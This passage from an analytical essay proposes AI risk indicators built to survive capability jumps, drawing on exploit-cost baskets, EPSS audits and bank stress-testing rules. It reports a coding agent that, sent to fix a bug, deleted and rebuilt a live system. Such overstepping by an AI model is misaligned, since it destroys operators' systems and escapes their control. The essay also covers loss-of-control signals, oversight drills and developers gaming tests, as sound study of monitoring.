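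Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to estimate how well a cap would work. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, ECI rose 52% as fast as it did for the best open-weight models overall (95% interval: 35 to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this result would transfer to the leading companies, but if it did, a cap would slow progress by about half at most. The 52% could be too low, because the data come from developers who had no cap. Under a cap, they would put more money and talent into the methods it still allowed.

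Loss can still be useful as a warning, even though it can't support a limit alone. A company has less reason to manipulate the loss it publishes if no limit depends on it, and a sudden drop is worth investigating.

### Thresholds in safety frameworks

AI developers already use capability measures in their safety frameworks, which set out what a company will do when its models reach certain abilities. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the threshold at which the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy considers AI to have dramatically accelerated progress. Capabilities must be improving, or Anthropic must expect them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and the automation of that research must be a plausible cause.

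Anthropic wrote in a filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR estimated the acceleration at about twofold, with an interval from 1.3 to 3, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The threshold is in the middle of that range, so the measurement can't settle whether Anthropic has crossed it. The answer also depends on what is causing the acceleration. METR thinks AI's own contribution probably explains most of it, while nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic is mainly getting the same boost from reinforcement learning that OpenAI got in 2024. If nostalgebraist is right, models could be improving just as fast without meeting the second condition.

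Laws often use computing power as a simpler threshold. California's law on frontier AI, for example, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. But 凤凰网 reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most Claude models released in 2026 used less than that in a single training run, including some that advanced the state of the art. Better training methods have weakened the link between computing power and capability, so a fixed threshold covers fewer of the models it was meant to cover.

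Anthropic's two conditions concern the speed and cause of AI progress, not attackers or defenders. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework was more closely tied to harm. It rated a model's cyber capability as High if the model removed existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks, for instance by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. This provision reflects the fact that the danger from one model depends on what else attackers can get, but it covers only rivals' releases. If patching became much faster, or attackers adopted new models much faster, the same capability would cause a different amount of harm, but the definition of High would not change.

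## How should an AI risk indicator be built to hold up?

A durable indicator has to show when the same AI capability starts to do more harm, or at least stop people from relying on the old number. Bank supervisors have faced this problem for decades, and several groups have begun to adapt risk management methods to AI.

### Key risk indicators for frontier AI

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an AI developer first decide how much risk is tolerable, then set paired thresholds for two kinds of indicator. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for danger, such as a benchmark score, and a key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. In the paper's invented example, a model that reaches 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, requires security level 3 to keep the chance of causing $500 million in damage below 1%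 a year. Setting any two of the risk tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determines the third.

The third figure comes from a model of how attacks happen, and that model can go out of date. If five times as many groups begin to attack, a score of 60% no longer corresponds to a 1% risk. Campos and colleagues therefore want developers to track outside indicators too, such as criminals' use of language models.

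Current practice falls short of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer's risk indicators a grade of 22%. The developer planned to measure accuracy on public biology benchmarks but never stated what accuracy would be concerning. Murray, Quarks and colleagues built the nine SaferAI attack models described earlier, and in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) they advise against basing decisions on the models' exact numbers. The experts they consulted disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance that an attack succeeds.

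### Measure what an attack costs

Counts of attacks arrive late and have gaps. The money, time and skill that an attack requires bear more directly on attackers' choices, and a laboratory can measure them before anyone attacks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists the cyber thresholds in developers' safety frameworks. Most describe abilities, such as finding zero-days. The threshold set by Magic, an AI company, also includes at least a tenfold drop in what an expert attacker pays to find a new zero-day.

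An analyst can track cost over time by using a fixed set of software flaws, much as a statistical office uses a fixed basket of goods to measure inflation. After each major model release, she measures the cost of a working exploit, including failed attempts. *FORGE* suggests that this is affordable. Its AI agents spent an average of $1.50 on each of 603 CVEs and exploited 409 of them, which comes to about $2.21 per success. But they attacked small applications built around the vulnerable code, without a real system's defences. OpenAI's pipeline spent roughly $1,300 per Linux exploit. The two figures differ almost 600-fold because the tasks differ, so a trend is meaningful only if the set of flaws stays the same.

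The basket also goes out of date, because newer models' training data may include exploits for older flaws. The analyst can replace it once a year and run one model on both baskets so that results from before and after the change can be compared. Suppose each exploit costs $400 with that model on the old basket and $600 on the new one, and the next model brings the cost on the new basket to $150. The cost has fallen to a quarter, from $600 to $150, and comparing $150 with $400 would understate the drop.

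### Keep the series apart

Capability, access, attempts and harm can each change without the others, so combining them in one number makes a break hard to locate. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes multiplying a model's training compute by its autonomy and its reach, each scored from 0 to 1. If autonomy doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 while reach halves from 0.5 to 0.25, the product stays the same, although the danger is of a different kind. Mehta recognises the related problem that a powerful but isolated model would score near zero until somebody connects it to other systems. Mehta therefore proposes a minimum value for reach and a new calculation whenever reach changes.

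With separate series, an analyst can see which measures changed and when. If exploits become cheaper but attempts stay flat, attackers may lack access to the new model or already have more targets than they can handle. If attempts rise while costs and access stay the same, she should check whether a new detection source explains the rise before attributing it to AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), incident reports rarely allow anyone to attribute a trend to AI with confidence, because unrelated factors could have caused it.

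This takes more work, because someone has to maintain every series and record each change in how it is measured, such as a new sensor or model version. When the method changes, running the old and new versions side by side for a few months shows how much of any jump comes from the method. Such a comparison would have kept the eighteenfold overnight rise in one flaw's EPSS score in June 2026 from alarming anyone.

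### Audit low scores at random

Defenders look hardest for attacks on high-scored flaws, so they can miss errors among the low scores. To find those errors, they can pick some low-scored flaws at random and search for attacks on them just as thoroughly. For EPSS, that would mean writing a signature for each selected flaw and running decoy machines that have it.

In the earlier example, 900 of 1,000 flaws scored 0.5%, and attackers began to use 5% of them. An audit of 200 of those 900 flaws would find about one attacked flaw before the change and about ten after it. An alarm set to go off at four or more attacked flaws would go off by chance in about 2% of audits and would catch the change 99% of the time. Ten attacked flaws in the sample would imply about 45 among all 900, with a plausible range of roughly 20 to 80.

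Detecting smaller changes requires much larger audits. To have an 84% chance of noticing that the exploitation rate had doubled from 0.5% to 1%, the analyst would need to check 2,000 flaws and set the alarm at 16 exploited ones. Many real EPSS scores are far below 0.5%, so detecting a doubling at those rates would require checking even more flaws.

AI could reduce the cost by writing the detection rules. *FORGE* also does this, and it produced rules for 380 of its 603 CVEs. When its developer ran 392 of these rules on 1,000 harmless web requests, 93.4% of them raised no false alarm. But in an audit that expects attacks on 0.5% of flaws, false alarms from the other 6.6% would outnumber real attacks, so a person would have to check every hit. The test also did not measure whether the rules catch real attacks.

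A laboratory can also audit low scores by trying to exploit the flaws itself. *FORGE* succeeded on 68.6% of CVEs with an EPSS score below 0.1% and on 62.5% of those with a score of 10% or more. For the web applications and libraries it covers, a low score therefore doesn't mean that a flaw is hard to exploit. But a success rate that is similar across scores can't help predict which flaws attackers will choose, so such an audit can't replace a search for real attacks.

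### Fix the alarm and the fallback in advance

Bank supervisors decide beforehand what happens when a risk model fails. Under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, a bank's model estimates each day a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. Supervisors count how many days the bank's loss exceeds the estimate over 250 trading days.

| Exceptions in a year | Zone | Multiplier for required capital |
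|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 |
| 5 to 9 | Amber | 1.70 to 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00, or the supervisor may forbid the model |

An accurate model averages 2.5 exceptions a year. If exceptions are independent, it reaches amber in about 11% of years and red in about one in 4,000. But thresholds high enough to keep false alarms this rare also miss bad models, and one that averages five exceptions a year still stays green in 44% of years.

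If a single trading desk has more than 12 exceptions, the bank must switch to a cruder standard formula for that desk. A missing figure counts as an exception, so a bank gains nothing by losing data. The Committee also requires a desk that fails a separate test of how well the model tracks its profits to pass that test again, and to have stayed within the exception limit for 12 months, before it can return to the model.

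Designers of AI indicators should be wary of copying one exemption. During a "major regime shift", supervisors may let desks keep their models if the banks update them quickly, on the reasoning that many accurate models would fail at once. For a score like EPSS, a regime shift is a reason to suspend the score. But the exemption does address the danger that everyone switches to a worse rule on the same day. In October 2023, a team that dropped an EPSS threshold of 10% for the common CVSS rule would have gone from 3,735 flaws to fix to 80,024. A fallback therefore has to be feasible as well as independent of the failed model.

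A published score should also state its conditions. For EPSS, the statement might say that the score estimates the chance of a detected attempt on a published CVE, was fitted to attacks between two given dates, and assumes that exploit code usually becomes public before attacks spread. A user who learns that the last condition no longer holds can then stop trusting low scores without waiting for proof that they are wrong.

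### A design for software exploitation

The table applies these rules to a score like EPSS. The thresholds are starting points based mostly on 2025 figures.

| Series | Source | Update | After a jump | Alarm | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a fixed basket of flaws that AI can exploit on a fixed budget | Laboratory tests | Each major model | Up | Share doubles | Stop treating missing exploit code as reassuring |
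| Cost per working exploit | Same tests | Each major model | Down | Tenfold drop in a year | Same |
| Best result from a model anyone can use | Same tests | Monthly | Up | Public model matches the result that set off the first alarm | Shorten patch deadlines for exposed machines |
| New CVEs | National Vulnerability Database | Monthly | Up | Three standard deviations above last year's average | Raise the workload forecast, leave scores alone |
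| Newly exploited flaws | Google's count | Monthly | Up | Cumulative sum for a 50% rise reaches 4 | Compare predicted and observed attacks by score band |
| Exploited zero-days | Google's count | Monthly | Up | 17 or more in a month | Take services off the public internet |
| Attacks on low-scored flaws | EPSS sensors | Monthly | Up | z above 3, or above 2 twice running | Suspend low scores |
| Random audit of 200 low-scored flaws | Decoys and new signatures | Quarterly | Up | Four or more attacked | Suspend low scores |
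| Victims and losses | Insurers, incident reports | Quarterly | Up, but late | 50% above the same quarter a year ago | Review the whole design |

A team that suspends low scores stops treating a low score as a reason to leave a flaw unpatched. It still fixes the flaws in KEV and those with high scores first, then uses its remaining capacity to patch internet-facing machines regardless of score. It goes back to relying on low scores once attacks on low-scoring flaws have matched a refitted model's predictions for three months in a row.

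The first three alarms can go off before any harm occurs, so they trigger only precautions that take little effort. Mehta's proposal makes a similar division, using measurements from the past few weeks or quarters to set the normal level of safeguards, which a dangerous test result can tighten immediately.

### Which alarms would have gone off in 2026?

Anyone who chooses thresholds now already knows what happened, so this comparison can show whether the design is workable but can't prove that it would have succeeded.

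| Series | Alarm in 2026 | Was it right? |
|---|---|---|
| Share AI can exploit | 7 April, with Mythos Preview | Yes |
| Cost per exploit | No comparable series | Unknown |
| Best public model | On the release of GPT-5.5 | Probably |
| New CVEs | Early April, from March's count | About workload, yes; about danger, no |
| Newly exploited flaws | From April's count, if Google had published it | Probably |
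| Exploited zero-days | From August's count | Yes |
| Attacks on low-scored flaws | No public data | Unknown |
| Random audit | Nobody ran one | Unknown |
| Victims and losses | No comparable series | Unknown |

The first row assumes that a standard basket would have shown the same leap as Anthropic's test with Firefox exploits. Once AI can exploit more than half of the basket, the share can no longer double, so this alarm can't go off again and the cost series would have to replace it.

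In the fourth row, the threshold is 5,755 monthly CVEs, which is three standard deviations of about 585 above 2025's average of about 4,000. March reached 5,930. Much of that rise came from wider cataloguing, and the number of flaws attacked soon after publication hardly changed in the first half of the year, so reading the alarm as a sign of danger would have been wrong at the time. A threshold of two standard deviations would have been crossed even earlier, by December's count of 5,495.

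The date in the fifth row is an estimate because Google's monthly figures are not public. Google's totals imply about 16 newly exploited flaws a month from January to July if n-days were evenly spread. At that rate, the cumulative sum gains about 1.2 a month and passes 4 in April. An analyst who had prepared for a doubling would have waited until August for an alarm. An analyst using VulnCheck's list would have had no alarm in the first half of the year, because its rise from about 450 to 495 flaws could be due to chance. But Google published its totals only at the end of September.

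The 22 zero-days in August are the clearest signal among the outcomes. If attacks were independent and averaged 8 a month, chance alone would produce a month with 17 or more about once in 22 years.

A team using this design would therefore have taken precautions from April on. Until July it would have had little evidence that they were needed, and its managers might well have called the alert a false alarm. The biggest gap is in the two series that would show whether low scores had failed. The EPSS developers and their partners could calculate one of these series from data they already have.

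### Risks with few or no past events

The design only partly applies to loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside human control. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, June 2026) lists 12 traces that such a system might leave, including unexpected copies of itself and traffic to the few cloud providers that run the most capable models. Nobody had confirmed a real incident by then, so the list could not be validated against one. The check on cloud traffic would also miss agents that run on local machines.

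Dangerous conditions are easier to measure than disasters. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists eight, such as an agent with more permissions than its task requires and an agent that acts faster than its overseers can detect and stop it. An operator can quantify the second. If an agent takes 30 actions a minute, the monitor raises an alert after 5 minutes, and a person needs another 10 to respond, the agent can take 450 actions before anyone intervenes. With a model that works twice as fast, the number rises to 900, which the operator can calculate before switching it on.

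An operator can choose which conditions to watch by borrowing reverse stress testing from banks. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes the method as starting from failure and working backward to its causes. The operator might ask what would have to go wrong for an agent to delete the company's backups, and then track each of those conditions.

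The four kinds of series then look like this:

| | Loss of control over an agent | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Tests of long, unsupervised tasks | Tests of help with dangerous laboratory work |
| Access | Permissions, speed relative to oversight | Availability of capable models without safeguards |
| Attempts | Actions beyond the assigned task | Suspicious requests and refused orders for genetic material |
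| Harm | Outages, lost data, failed shutdowns | Outbreaks, which should stay at zero |

Near misses can partly replace disasters as data for a risk indicator. Bollinger and colleagues cite a December 2025 incident in which an Amazon coding agent, assigned a routine bug fix, deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. They also describe an observatory that has collected hundreds of reports of concerning behaviour from conversations that users posted publicly. But a rise in such reports may mean only that more people use agents or post about them, so the indicator should use a rate, such as incidents per million tasks, instead of a raw count.

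Drills can replace the random audit. An operator can plant harmless violations in an agent's records and count how many the overseers catch. If the operator plants 60 and the overseers catch them all, they probably miss less than 5% of such violations. A drill tests the overseers, not the agent, and real violations may be harder to spot than planted ones.

An indicator built to survive capability jumps loses calibration, because there are too few outcomes to check its probabilities against. Even after ten years without a catastrophe, the yearly chance of one could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If a capability jump happened a year ago, the one quiet year since then rules out almost nothing. Aviation regulators can require fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours because airlines fly enough for people to check much of the reasoning behind that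 figure. For AI, *Dark Speculation* (2025) points out that many possible harms have never occurred and that nobody can list them all. An indicator for such risks can show that conditions have become more dangerous, but any probability of disaster it gave would be mostly expert judgment.

### Objections

Attackers' costs are hard to measure, and they drift. Nobody published a consistent cost series in 2026, and a laboratory can't measure what attackers gain from a break-in. The design therefore uses cost only to raise an alarm, which requires much less accuracy than a forecast. A 50% error in the cost of an exploit would ruin a prediction of attack rates but would rarely hide a tenfold drop in that cost.

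More series also bring more false alarms. If each of the nine had a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 37%. Requiring two alarms before any expensive step would lower the chance of false alarms triggering one to about 7%. However, the series aren't fully independent, since one new detection source could raise several counts together. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends deciding in advance how many false alarms and missed events are tolerable, and resetting thresholds on a schedule and after major changes.

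Simply retraining the indicator might be enough. The best evidence comes from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies behind much of the US mortgage market. From 2002 their regulator calculated every quarter whether they could survive a severe downturn. They passed all 24 tests, and in September 2008 the government had to take them over. Frame, Gerardi and Willen found in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* that the regulator had fitted its model to mortgages from 1979 to 1997 and never updated it. Defaults in the crisis were four to five times the forecast. When Frame and colleagues refitted the same model every quarter, its default forecasts began to rise in 2005. Adding inputs such as credit scores would have revealed a shortage of capital a year before the takeover.

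Retraining would therefore have helped a great deal, and EPSS can be retrained sooner because its outcomes arrive within 30 days. Frequent retraining may be enough to keep a score mostly accurate when thousands of outcomes arrive promptly each month. But mortgage lending changed over several years, and lenders record nearly every default, whereas some attacks go unrecognised by any sensor. Retraining can't correct for those attacks, so even a frequently updated score needs the random audit.

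Finally, people can game published rules. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) proposed to publish the models behind its bank stress tests and invite comments on changes to them. Governor Barr (2025) objected in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that banks would game the models and that the test could become an "ossified exercise". Governor Waller (2025) replied in a statement of the same title that openness would make the process fairer and that outside feedback would improve the models. The mortgage case supports Barr's concern about ossification, since the law required the regulator to publish its model in full, and Frame and colleagues suggest that this made changes cumbersome.

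An AI indicator can keep most of the benefits of openness if its alarm rules are public and its basket of flaws and audit sample stay secret until after each test. Attackers have little reason to game the counts, since staying below an alarm threshold would mean attacking less, but AI developers have more to gain because a low test result can spare them expensive safeguards. Mehta considers such gaming the most important weakness of the proposal and again turns to banking, where a bank's own models can't reduce its calculated risk below 72.5% of the standard formula's result. Similarly, developers would publish both their own figure and one from standard rules, and outside auditors would examine any gap.
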